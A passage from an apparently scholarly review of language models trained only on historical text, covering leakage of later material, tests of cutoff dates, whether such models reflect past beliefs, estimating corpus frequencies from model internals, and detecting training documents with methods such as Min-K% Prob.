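Kocur searched for such material before training, using words like "gestapo", copyright notices and late dates. "Hitler" appeared in 331 documents. Many apparent leaks were false alarms. Stalin was a surname in the press of 1914, a loan issued in 1908 ran until 1968, and scanning software had changed the year 1289 to 1989 in an encyclopedia. Kocur removed 2.47 percent of the text, including some duplicates, and estimates that between 0.04 and 0.38 percent of the remaining text was still too late. Most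 of the documents known to be too late are modern translations of older works.

Classical Chinese texts are harder to date because the open collections do not record when a book appeared. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. Under this rule, the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, counted as a mention of the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting corpus had very little text from after 1644, but it did contain twentieth-century material. Liu then used a language model to sort 9,643 books based on their titles, categories, lengths and first 160 characters, and added rules to delete passages that mentioned later reigns or modern scholars. Liu checked the result by searching for signs of late text that the rules had not used. At least four whole books were probably too late, and one medical classic still contained 2,741 notes by an editor from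 1924.

Leakage is also a problem for talkie. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, although Levine and colleagues had used a classifier to remove anachronistic documents. The 13-billion-parameter version contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Post-training also introduces modern influences. To turn talkie into a chatbot, Levine and colleagues began with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works, then used one of Anthropic's Claude models to judge talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this gave talkie some modern habits, and the smaller version wrote in bulleted lists afterward. Luo and colleagues were stricter, requiring every word in their example answers to come from the pre-1913 passage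 on which the answer was based, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". But Claude still wrote the questions for their first thousand examples. Researchers can avoid these effects of post-training by using the base model.

### Does the cutoff hold?

A common test of a model's cutoff uses surprisal, the training loss measured on a new text, usually in bits per character or byte. If the cutoff holds, surprisal should be higher for descriptions of events after it. Luo and colleagues tested this with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. Surprisal rose around the cutoff for TypewriterLM and other historical models, but stayed flat for a modern Llama model. Levine and colleagues found a similar rise after 1930 for talkie, using nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*.

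Liu's version has better controls. The test text was a set of court annals compiled between 1914 and 1927 that narrate events from 1645 to 1911 year by year. For events up to 1820, Lüshi-1840 needed 0.96 times as many bits per character as Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model. For events after 1840 it needed 1.33 times as many, a rise of 38 percent. Modern models showed no such rise relative to one another. Some models trained on old text without an 1840 cutoff showed a smaller rise, so a rise alone can't establish a model's cutoff date.

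Liu therefore trained two smaller models on the same text, except that one also received later court records and books, which made up 2.7 percent of its corpus. The addition removed about half of the rise. The two models performed almost identically on events up to the 1810s and diverged from the 1820s, when the added records begin. This is good evidence that surprisal responds to what is in the corpus. It also shows that the effective cutoff of Lüshi-1840 is closer to 1820 than to 1840, because officials did not compile the chronicles of the reign that began in 1821 until 1856.

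Testing a model with the same words used to filter its corpus may only confirm that the filter ran. Kocur avoided this by also testing 14 modern words that the filter did not use, including the Polish for "penicillin", "radar" and "helicopter". These were about as hard for the largest model to predict as the filtered words, at 4.0 and 3.9 bits per byte respectively, compared with 0.9 for words from the period.

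Luo and colleagues also asked models to explain events and give their years. Under a relaxed criterion, an answer counted if it added correct information to the question, even without the right year. A tuned version of TypewriterLM met this criterion for 20.3 percent of events before its cutoff and 0.6 percent of those after it. Because the model failed on most events before its cutoff too, the 0.6 percent should be compared with the 20.3 percent. The ratio suggests leakage equivalent to the training data covering about 3 percent of later events as thoroughly as earlier ones, or less if the judging model wrongly accepted a few answers.

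None of these tests is sensitive enough to find small amounts of late text. Liu's surprisal test did not detect the late books and notes that the search of the corpus had found. Liu's first model was much more contaminated, but only one kind of test showed it. When the prompt listed the emperors' reign names up to the one current in 1840, the model continued with the next. Later beliefs are even harder to detect than later facts. Luo and colleagues point out that social values from after 1913 may have leaked into their model even if it states no facts from after that date.

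A model can also answer questions about things that its corpus never mentions. Kocur's largest model dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, as though this were a union of dynasties. A model would presumably also give a fluent answer to a question about a belief that nobody held at the time. Researchers should search the corpus for the subject before treating such an answer as evidence.

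### Can a modern model stand in for an old one?

Training from scratch is useful because what a modern model learned from later texts can show in its imitations of older prose. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and asked it to continue them in the same style. Another model, trained to date prose, then estimated when each continuation was written. Most of GPT-4o's continuations looked like twenty-first-century prose, even when the prompt included 20 examples. Continuations by GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, had almost the same spread of estimated dates as the real passages.

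Further training on about 2,000 period passages made a smaller version of GPT-4o equally convincing to the dating model. Underwood and his coauthors then ran a harder test with human readers. They chose 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently at the time, such as beriberi, which many blamed on a fungus rather than a poor diet. They further trained new copies of the smaller model on questions and answers based on these passages, and tested each copy only on questions it had not been trained on. They then asked experts to pick the one genuine passage from a set that also included three answers from modern models. The experts picked the genuine passage 56 percent of the time and the answer from a further-trained copy 30 percent of the time. Random guessing would have picked each about 25 percent of the time. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*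 (Fittschen, Li et al., 2026) also found that models trained from scratch stayed within period boundaries better than further-trained ones.

Kocur's results for Polish spelling show how much prompting can change a modern base model's output. Before 1918, some periodicals used "komisya" (commission) and others "komisja", but later print kept only the second form. Two modern Polish models used the newer ending in 96 and 99 percent of cases. Stating in the prompt that the text came from a newspaper of 1905 changed almost nothing. Including four passages that used only the older ending reduced the figures to 45 and 77 percent, still far above the zero percent in the passages.

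*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a broader English test with 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. In 359 of them, the model fills a gap in a passage or supplies its missing first sentence. Another 273 ask for a short passage or a line of dialogue from a particular point of view, and the other 234 test knowledge, inference and whether the model declines to answer what nobody then knew. One question asks the model to explain, in the voice of an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922, how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. The genuine answer credits Indians, while one of the wrong answers, from a British colonial report of 1882, credits Macaulay. Both are authentic opinions from the period, so a model can't find the right one by style alone.

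The researchers scored models in two ways. For open models, they checked whether the genuine answer had a higher probability per token than the wrong ones. They also let models write their own answers, which a Claude model compared with genuine and wrong answers. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Model | Method | Filling gaps | Writing from a point of view | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
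| talkie, base | Probability | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| talkie's modern twin | Probability | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Probability | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, further trained on period text | Probability | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |
| talkie, tuned | Written answers | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Written answers | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

The comparison between talkie and its twin is the most informative, because the two differ only in their training text. Training on old text roughly doubled the score for filling gaps and nearly doubled the score for writing. Some of this advantage must come from style, because modern language models wrote many of the wrong answers and a model trained on the web tends to give modern wording a higher probability. That is probably why Qwen 2.5 scored below chance on the long answers.

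Even talkie does poorly in the writing category, where points of view matter most. It chose correctly 24.9 percent of the time. Questions have three to seven wrong answers, so guessing would succeed 12.5 to 25 percent of the time if each has one right answer. Underwood and colleagues describe how a researcher could use a better model to measure changes in manners. The researcher would test how the probability the model assigns to advice from a 1910 conduct book changes as the prompt names different years, countries and genres. Underwood and colleagues conclude that no model they tested is good enough for this.

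When models wrote their own answers, the best commercial ones did much better than the others. GPT-6 Astra's lead over the tuned talkie in the writing category means that readers would prefer its answer about 69 percent of the time, based on the researchers' comparison with human judges. GPT-6 Astra's answers were still recognizable as imitations. The leading models filled dialogue with "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have used them, and portrayed women as too pious. A model that can write one plausible answer is useful in a classroom, but its probabilities may not match how often people wrote such things.

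Neither kind of model reliably keeps to one year. The historian Benjamin Breen (2026), in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, asked the tuned talkie 100 times what year it was, and the median answer was about 1860. In one reply it named James Buchanan, who left office in 1861, as president. When the prompt gives no date, talkie's answers therefore mix opinions from a century or more. The tuning makes this worse, because the etiquette books shift the chatbot's answers towards the Victorian period. Naming a date only partly helps. In Chronologic, the base model's prose looked about 30 years too modern on average, and the tuned model's about 13.

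### Texts and minds

Some people who build or use these models hope to do more than measure text. Underwood and colleagues report that some behavioral scientists expect the models to reproduce the "collective mentality" of the writers in the corpus. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth hope to reconstruct the "thought worlds" of the past and to extend measures of attitudes and beliefs backwards in time. They have trained Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. They argue that historians can't forget how events turned out and that this knowledge can't be removed from a modern model, whereas a model with a cutoff was never trained on it.

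Poibeau (2026), in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, replies that such models capture the structure of the surviving archives, not past minds or populations. Literacy, genre and accidents of preservation determined what those archives contain. Poibeau distinguishes claims about texts, claims about discourse and claims about populations, each needing more support than the last. For example, a model might give a high probability to arguments against women's suffrage, which could show that such arguments were common in the corpus. A researcher would need to know that the corpus represents public debate before concluding that the arguments were common in that debate, and would need evidence from outside the corpus to conclude that most people agreed with them.

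*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) uses talkie in psychological research and similarly states that talking to such a model does not establish what people of the period believed. Surviving text over-represents literate people with ties to institutions, and digitization and scanning can add to the imbalance. Researchers can check a model of an era against opinion polls only where a poll asked the same question, and talkie's training data ends several years before the earliest polls.

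The makeup of the corpora supports these objections. When Breen asked 70 copies of talkie about themselves, the answers overwhelmingly described men, often living in London, with occupations such as physician, journalist and "gentleman". Weighting cannot recover the opinions of people who left no text. For Wieszcz-XIX, a single library in Kraków supplied nearly four fifths of the text, and this affects even spelling. Most of the corpus comes from Austria-Hungary, where the newer ending accounts for 24 percent of cases in print, compared with 52 percent in the Russian Empire and 7 percent in the German Empire.

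This is a convincing criticism of using a model to study populations, but not of using it to measure its corpus. An archive dominated by London gentlemen should produce a model that writes like them. It is still unclear whether the model reproduces their opinions in the same proportions as the archive.

### Checking the model against its own text

Researchers could answer this by asking the model a question and comparing its response with what the text contains. No published study appears to have done so for beliefs. The closest comparisons concern spelling and the coverage of events.

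Kocur used the same method to count the two Polish endings in model output and in text from the corpus that the model had not seen. The largest model used the newer ending in 27.3 percent of cases when continuing neutral prompts, compared with 32.8 percent in the unseen text. Kocur calls the two rates indistinguishable, but each has a margin of error of about 16 points. The model's rate is 5.5 points lower, with an interval from 28 points lower to 17 points higher. The margins are probably so wide because most periodicals kept to one spelling, so each passage counts as little more than a single observation. More samples would easily narrow them.

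Liu counted how many six-character sequences in the court annals also occurred in the training text. The table compares this count with surprisal relative to Qwen2.5-7B.

| Years of the events | Sequences found in the training text | Relative surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1820 | 17% | 0.96 |
| 1820s | 13% | 1.04 |
| 1830s | 10% | 1.10 |
| 1840s | 9% | 1.20 |
| Later | 2 to 4% | 1.31 in the 1850s, 1.45 at the end |

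Probing the model and counting directly put the periods in the same order. This agreement shows that a model predicts an account of events better when it was trained on similar accounts, but not whether it would reproduce the balance between two opposing opinions of those events.

Kocur's work on prejudice comes closer to measuring beliefs, but it has no count of prejudice in the training texts to compare against. Of the largest model's 2,577 continuations of neutral prompts, 320 (12.4 percent) mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of these and judged 3 to be prejudiced, too few for a useful estimate. When five language models were used to judge an earlier set, the highest rate was 6.3 times the lowest. A random sample of passages from the corpus, judged by the same standard, could serve as the reference, since the prompts came from documents that named no group and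 their original continuations therefore can't be used.

*Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) reports changes in social bias across models further trained on books from different decades. When a prompt described someone defacing a monument, for example, the share of answers that associated the act with Islam rose from 22 percent for the 1950s to 48 percent for the 2010s. The paper relates these trends to events such as the attacks of September 2001. But the models had already learned from modern text, so their answers may not reflect the books alone. The trends' agreement with historical events is also weaker evidence than a count of such associations in the books.

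Researchers could test whether a base model's probabilities reflect the share of opinions in its training text, because TypewriterLM and Wieszcz-XIX have both been released with their texts. They could pick an issue on which opinion changed, such as votes for women, and use a classifier to find the share of documents in favor in each decade. They could then compare these shares with the model's probabilities after prompts dated to the same decades. A century of changing opinion should provide much more variation than the nearly identical modern corpora used to study political stances. Training models with different cutoffs would provide a second check, since a model trained on text up to 1913 should differ from one trained on text up to 1946 by about as much as their texts do.

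Scanning errors would affect the reference counts. In the passages that Kocur could correct by hand, 0.68 percent of characters were wrong. If such errors fell at random, a search for a ten-letter word would miss about 7 percent of its occurrences. Nine of the 20 passages could not be corrected, often because the software had mixed the lines of neighboring columns. A classifier could easily attribute an argument in such a passage to the wrong side. However, the model was trained on the same damaged pages, so researchers should run the count on the uncorrected scanned text, not on a cleaner edition.

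## Facts: estimating how often something appeared from what the model knows

Facts are easier to check than opinions, because an answer such as "Paris" is right or wrong and researchers can search a corpus for the names involved. Models recall a fact more reliably the more often it appeared in their training text. Several groups have measured this relationship, and one has tried to use it in reverse, taking measurements on a model to estimate how often a name appeared in its training text.

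These studies treat a fact as a subject (France), a relation (capital) and an object (Paris). The reference count is the number of times the subject and object appear together, so it includes text that mentions France and Paris but not that Paris is the capital.

### Recall rises with frequency

*Snoopy* (Razeghi, Mekala and colleagues, 2022) was an early tool for studying the effect. It plotted the accuracy of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, against how often words and numbers appeared in the Pile. GPT-J multiplied more accurately when the numbers were common in the corpus.

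*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) tested OLMo 7B on 1,197 facts, each translated into 12 languages, and counted the documents in Dolma that mentioned both a fact's subject and its object. After about 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the probability of correct recall correlated at 0.93 with the logarithm of this count. The correlation was weak after 41 billion tokens but reached 0.95 by 125 billion. These figures appear to describe groups of facts with similar counts, so they don't show how much recall varies among individual facts within a group.

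Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, had more control over the text. They trained eight models of 172 to 432 million parameters on the same copy of English Wikipedia and counted the sentences that mentioned both halves of each fact, allowing for alternative names. For each fact, a model scored one sentence per possible answer ("The capital of Uganda is Kampala" and so on), and the fact counted as recalled if the correct sentence scored highest. They fitted this curve to the results:

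share recalled = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

Here x is the number of sentences and α describes how quickly a model learns from repetition. The fitted values of α ranged from 0.084 for the smaller GPT-2 model to 0.120 for the larger Llama model. The table shows the curve's values for these two models.

| Sentences mentioning the fact | α = 0.084 | α = 0.120 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 10 | 28% | 34% |
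| 100 | 40% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 62% |

The curve describes rare facts better than common ones. For facts with at least 1,024 sentences, the models' actual accuracy was between 79 and 89 percent, far above the values in the last row. Most of the facts were much rarer, so they probably had the most influence on the fit.

Two studies from 2026 found the same pattern with other counts. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that nanochat, a family of small open models, was more than twice as accurate on questions with frequent answers as on questions with rare ones. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) separates how often a person or thing appears from how often the name used in the question appears. Pythia 12B's accuracy rose with both, but it was more closely related to the frequency of the person or thing.

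### Why accuracy is hard to turn into a count

The curve rises so slowly that a small error in accuracy becomes a large error in the estimated count. Suppose a researcher tests the larger Llama model on 400 facts that all appeared equally often, and it recalls 49 percent of them. The curve gives about 100 sentences per fact. But with 400 facts, the accuracy has a margin of error of about 5 points, which corresponds to a range of 45 to 240 sentences. Using the curve for the smaller GPT-2 model by mistake would give 730. If the corpus were secret, the researcher would not know which curve applied or which facts had appeared equally often. A single fact is even less informative, because the model either recalls it or does not.

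Accuracy also levels off for very rare and very common facts. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia and asked them to complete sentences about people, places and works of varying fame. Their accuracy was 66 percent when the subject and the answer often appeared together, but only 7.4 percent overall, so it must have been close to zero for most of the rarer facts. At that level, a test can't distinguish a fact that appeared once from one that appeared ten times. Multiple-choice tests such as Christoph's probably do better, since the model only has to rank the right answer above the other options.

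For common facts, more exposure makes little difference. OLMo 1B scored 66 percent on the frequent pairs, the same as Gottesman's models, and Pythia 1.4B scored 67 percent. Gottesman and colleagues used at most 4.7 percent as many training tokens as the developers of similarly sized models, so the other corpora presumably mentioned these facts far more often. In Christoph's experiment, larger models were better at rare facts but not consistently better at common ones. The smaller Llama model recalled 88.7 percent of the most frequent facts, and the larger one recalled 85.4 percent.

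Models can also learn a fact from text that does not state it, or answer correctly without having learned it. Liu and colleagues show how often counts fail to predict recall for individual facts. For each language, they looked for the count threshold that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it did not.

| Language | Best threshold, in documents | Facts classified correctly | Facts recalled despite a lower count |
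|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 82% | 7 |
| Spanish | 12 | 60% | 169 |
| Russian | 370 | 72% | 330 |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 83% | 209 |

The threshold is less useful than its 82 percent accuracy in English suggests. The model recalled about 80 percent of the English facts, so predicting that it would recall every fact would have been almost as accurate. Only 7 of the threshold's roughly 215 mistakes in English were rare facts that the model recalled, and the rest were common facts that it missed. In Arabic, nearly all the mistakes were rare facts that it recalled. Whether the model recalls a fact is therefore poor evidence of whether that fact was common or rare in the corpus.

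Liu and colleagues attribute most of the surprising successes to transfer from English, meaning that the model had learned the fact from English text and could produce it in Arabic, especially when the fact involved proper names. Many of these successes concerned relations with few possible answers, such as the continent a place is on, where a guess has a fair chance of being right. The counts are also less certain for languages that share an alphabet, because a search for "France" and "Paris" finds both English and French documents.

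A model may also use how often something is mentioned as a clue. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that OLMo 2's corpus mentions large countries more often than small ones, with a correlation of 0.62 between log area and log number of mentions. A model could therefore answer many questions about which of two countries is larger by choosing the one with more mentions, even if it had never seen either country's area.

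Some of the disagreement comes from the counts. Writers also call the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, "Buffalo", "the Bills" or "the team". A search for the full name misses these mentions, and a search for "Buffalo" also finds the city. Gottesman and colleagues used software to work out which person or thing each phrase in their corpus referred to. When they retrieved long lists of passages about an entity, more than 97 percent of the results were correct, compared with as low as 27 percent for ordinary text searches. They found that models learned facts better from passages that named both entities outright than from passages that used words like "the team", so a model can learn one fact better than another with the same count.

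Another difficulty is that in *NanoKnow*, accuracy still rose with the frequency of the answer, though less steeply, when the prompt included a passage containing the relevant information. Part of the effect may therefore be unrelated to remembering the fact. Common names may be easier for a model to produce.

### Linear relational embeddings

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for a better signal of frequency inside the model. In word embeddings, subtracting the vector for "France" from the vector for "Paris" and adding the vector for "Spain" gives a result close to the vector for "Madrid". Earlier work had found that how well this arithmetic works depends on how frequent the words are. Merullo and colleagues tested whether something similar holds for facts in language models.

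As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". The hidden state for "Davis" in a middle layer, s, carries information about the musician. The hidden state for the final "the" in the last layer, o, determines the next token, which should be "trumpet". The computation that leads from s to o passes through many layers and is far from linear. Yet Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that a simple formula reproduces its result for some relations:

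o ≈ βWs + b

W is a matrix (a grid of numbers), b is a list of numbers, and β is a scaling factor. All three stay the same for every subject in the relation, so the formula that gives "trumpet" for Miles Davis should also give "guitar" for Cat Stevens. Such a formula is called a linear relational embedding.

Researchers derive W and b from eight examples of the relation. For each example, they calculate how much every number in o would change if they changed each number in s very slightly. These rates of change form a matrix J, called the Jacobian. W is the average of the eight Jacobians, and b is the average of o − Js over the examples. If s and o were single numbers, this would amount to drawing tangents to a curve at eight points and averaging their slopes and intercepts. Because the averaged slope is too shallow, Hernandez and colleagues multiply W by a β greater than 1. They used one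 β for each model, while Merullo and colleagues used one for each relation.

Faithfulness is one of two measures of how well the formula works. It is the share of subjects for which the formula and the full model give the same top answer. That answer doesn't have to be correct, so the formula could have a faithfulness of 100 percent even if the model is wrong about every musician. In GPT-J, almost half of the 47 relations Hernandez and colleagues tested had a faithfulness above 60 percent.

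Causality tests whether the formula can be used to change the model's answer. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, researchers take the final hidden state for Cat Stevens, o′, and solve the formula for the change in s that would produce it. With β set to 1, that is

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

In practice, they use an approximate inverse of W because the exact one magnifies noise. They add Δs to the hidden state for "Davis" and let the model finish its computation. The edit succeeds if the top answer is now "guitar", and causality is the share of edits that succeed. Merullo and colleagues prefer causality to faithfulness because a model early in training often gives the same answer to everything, which makes faithfulness misleadingly high.

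Both measures check only the first token of an answer, which can produce misleading results. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) first found 100 percent faithfulness for the birth years of US presidents in Olmo 3, because the first token was a blank space, which the formula and the model both predicted every time. After a correction, faithfulness was 74 percent. When they asked which university a person had attended, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people.

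### Co-occurrence and the quality of the formula

Merullo and colleagues studied 25 factual relations with 10,488 different subjects and objects, but dropped one relation from the analysis because 74 percent of its answers were "Antarctica". They tested GPT-J, trained on the Pile, and two sizes of OLMo, trained on Dolma. For the OLMo models, they searched the roughly 2 trillion tokens of Dolma in the same sequences that the models had processed, and counted exactly how often subjects and objects had appeared together by each of eight checkpoints. The search took about a day on 900 processors.

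Causality correlated at 0.82 with the logarithm of how often a relation's subjects and objects co-occurred. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once the average number of co-occurrences reached a threshold that differed between models:

| Model | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 1,097 |
| OLMo 7B | 1,998 |
| OLMo 1B | 4,447 |

The paper's abstract gives the first two figures in the reverse order. The smaller OLMo needed more than twice as many co-occurrences as the larger one, but three models are too few to establish how the threshold depends on size. The timing of the co-occurrences during training did not matter. Relations that passed the threshold within the first 41 billion tokens usually had a good formula by then.

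These thresholds apply to the average count over a relation, not to individual facts, so a few very famous pairs could lift a relation above the threshold even if most of its pairs were rare. Good formulas formed consistently above the threshold, but some also formed below it. A poor formula therefore suggests a low average count, but a good one doesn't prove a high count.

Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker relationship in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Over 28 relations, faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the number of documents that mentioned both subject and object, and of 0.57 with the number that mentioned the object. They measured faithfulness instead of causality and counted whole documents, so their study isn't a direct replication. With 28 relations, the interval around 0.46 is also wide, from about 0.10 to 0.71. Still, a correlation that depends so much on the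 details is a concern for anyone who wants to estimate frequency in the corpus from the formula's quality.

Another measure predicted faithfulness better, with a correlation of 0.74. Rohweder and colleagues gave the model only a subject and the words "is known for", and used its hidden states to estimate how readily it would produce the relation's answer. The answer ranked high for a country's capital and low for a person's mother. They suggest that a relation has a good formula when its answer is among the first things the model associates with the subject. If so, the measure may depend on how prominent a fact is among everything written about its subject, as well as on how often it appears. A famous person's mother could appear in thousands of documents and still be a minor part of what the corpus contains about that person.

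### Estimating counts in a second model

Merullo and colleagues then used random forests to estimate, from the model, how often a fact's object appeared in the corpus, or how often its subject and object appeared together. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. The inputs for each fact were the model's log probability for the correct answer, the model's accuracy, and measures of how well the linear formula worked. The researchers tested each forest on relations it had not been fitted to, so it could not simply learn that capital cities are common and constellations rare.

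The more demanding test was transfer to another model. They fitted the random forest to measurements from OLMo 7B and counts from Dolma. They then applied it to measurements from GPT-J and compared the estimates with counts from the Pile. They also did the reverse. The table gives the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the true count.

| What they estimated | Model tested | Random forest | Guessing the mean |
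|---|---|---|---|
| Count of the object | GPT-J | 65% | 31% |
| Count of the object | OLMo 7B | 49% | 41% |
| Count of subject and object together | GPT-J | 76% | 57% |
| Count of subject and object together | OLMo 7B | 68% | 67% |

The first row is the best evidence for the method. A random forest given only log probabilities and accuracy, without the measures of the linear formula, estimated the frequency of 42 percent of GPT-J's objects to within a factor of ten. So the formula's quality contains information about the corpus that the model's answers alone do not, and some of that information carries over to a model trained on another corpus. This is encouraging for the many models whose developers publish the parameters but not the data. The method would not work on a model available only through a chat window or a programming interface, because the researcher needs the hidden states,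 and it would not show whether the corpus included one particular document.

Even when 65 percent of the estimates are within a factor of ten, they are very rough. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 95 percent of the estimates are within a factor of about 125. An estimate of 10,000 would then have a range from 80 to 1.25 million. That could distinguish a capital city from an obscure village, but not from another capital city.

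The results were also much weaker in the other direction. On OLMo, the full method beat guessing by only 8 points, and the version without the formula's measures did no better than guessing, at 41 percent. Two models and two corpora are too few to tell which result is more typical. Fitting the random forest on several open models at once might make it more reliable, and more searchable corpora are now available for trying this.

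On GPT-J, the method estimated 76 percent of pair counts within a factor of ten, compared with 65 percent of object counts. Pairs were easier because their counts vary less, and guessing the mean put 57 percent of them within the same range. On OLMo, the method beat guessing by only one percentage point. These weak results on pairs are a serious limitation, because the pair count is the closest of these counts to how often the fact appeared. The count for "trumpet" includes mentions of trumpets in orchestras and jazz bands, so it is a poor measure of how often anyone wrote that Miles Davis played the trumpet.

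### Two estimates for Princess Diana

One published example shows how wrong an individual estimate can be. Princess Diana was the mother of both Prince William and Prince Harry, so the method produces two estimates of how often "Princess Diana" appeared. The true count was 27,094. The random forest's estimate from Prince William was 5,826, which is 4.7 times too low but still a success by the paper's standard of being within a factor of ten. Its estimate from Prince Harry was 131, which is 207 times too low.

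The number of times a name appears in a corpus is the same whichever son a researcher asks about, but the random forest's estimate can change because all its inputs come from the question about a particular son. If the model is less confident about who Prince Harry's mother is, the estimate for "Princess Diana" falls.

A person's mother is also a poor choice of relation. In Olmo 3, Rohweder and colleagues found that the linear formula for people's mothers matched the model's answer only 7 percent of the time. Also, 61 percent of the mothers in the dataset share the first token of their name with another mother, so a method that checks only that token can't tell them apart. If the token is "Princess", for example, the answer could be Diana or any other princess. A model can also confuse two subjects with similar names, in which case the estimate would describe the wrong one. When Rohweder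 and colleagues probed Olmo 3 about the actor Barry Sobel, the strongest associations included "Jewish" and "Israel", which they trace to the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel.

Averaging the two estimates for Diana on a logarithmic scale gives 874, which is still 31 times too low. However, the two estimates differ by a factor of 44, so a researcher could tell that something was wrong even if the corpus were secret. Researchers can run the same check on a larger scale with objects that have many subjects, such as countries with many landmarks. Wide disagreement would be a good reason to discard an estimate, but agreement would not prove it right, since all the estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

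### Stereotypes and other relations

Merullo and colleagues left stereotypes and other non-factual relations out of their main study, so nobody knows whether the method can estimate how common a stereotype is. They explain that a model may associate pilots with men, but "pilot" doesn't lead to the word "man" the way "France" leads to "Paris". In a side test of eight commonsense relations, such as the usual color of a fruit, the correlation between co-occurrence and the quality of the formula was only 0.42, about half the figure for facts.

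A test could use the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues, which includes seven relations for implicit biases, such as the gender associated with an occupation. These relations have only 213 examples, and GPT-J gave the expected answer for 96 of them. Rohweder and colleagues included relations that link first names to a religion and to a birthplace, and the formula matched Olmo 3's answer for 97 percent of names in both. But they found that a formula can do well simply because there are few possible answers, and gender is an extreme case. A high match therefore doesn't mean that the corpus often mentions the names and answers together.

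Precision would be a problem even if the method worked as well for stereotypes as it does for facts. The share of women among engineers depends on two pair counts, one for each gender, and the method estimates pair counts worst. Suppose a corpus pairs "engineer" with "she" 2,000 times and with "he" 8,000 times, a 20 percent share for "she". If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, the estimated share could be anywhere from 0.2 to 96 percent. Errors that affected both counts equally would cancel out, but the example of the two princes suggests that researchers can't rely on this.

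Researchers could test this directly with an existing corpus. Thaler and colleagues have already counted gendered words for 220 occupations in Dolma, and OLMo 7B is one of the models Merullo and colleagues measured. Researchers could compute the quality of the linear formula for each occupation and gender, estimate the shares, and compare them with those counts. They could also check whether these estimates are closer to the counts than the share of "she" in the model's ordinary output, which is much easier to obtain.

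## When the corpus is secret: detection tests, free sampling and recovered text

Researchers can use a model's hidden states to estimate how often a name appeared in the training data, but the counts are very rough, and the method works only if the developer has released the model's parameters. Some other methods for studying a secret corpus can establish only that a text was present. Others estimate proportions, though often of something much broader than a belief or a stereotype.

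| Method | What it measures | What it requires | How researchers have checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection test for a document | Presence | Token probabilities | Texts planted at random in a corpus |
| Order test for a dataset | Presence | Token probabilities | Datasets planted up to 100 times |
| Sampling from an empty prompt | Proportions of any kind of text | A base model | Only indirectly, by searching an open corpus for a model's output |
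| Inference from a tokenizer | Proportions of languages and broad sources | The tokenizer's list of merges | Tokenizers trained on known mixtures |
| Asking for a distribution | Proportions of possible answers | A chatbot | Counts in a different, public corpus |

### Detecting a single document

A detection test, or membership inference attack, uses a model's probabilities to estimate whether a particular document was in its training corpus. Training on a document lowers its loss, so the simplest test treats a low loss as evidence that the document was in the corpus. But predictable text, such as a standard copyright notice, would have a low loss even in a document that the developer never used.

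Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, therefore proposed Min-K% Prob, a test that uses only the least predictable words. They reasoned that a new document usually contains a few words with very low probabilities, such as an unexpected name, and that a document from the corpus is less likely to. In the earlier notation,

score = average of log m(w | s) over the k percent of tokens with the lowest m(w | s)

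With k set to 20, the score is the average log-probability of the least likely 20% of tokens. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens, eight with a probability of 0.5 and two with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.03. The score is the average of −4.61 and −3.51, or −4.06. If training on the sentence raised the two low probabilities to 0.1 and 0.2, the score would rise to −1.96, while the average over all ten tokens would rise only from −1.37 to −0.95. The test classifies a document as training data if its score is above a chosen threshold.

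The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a random document from the corpus scores higher than a random document from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Across five models, Min-K% Prob had an average AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the loss alone. Longer texts and larger models made detection easier.

### Old documents and new ones

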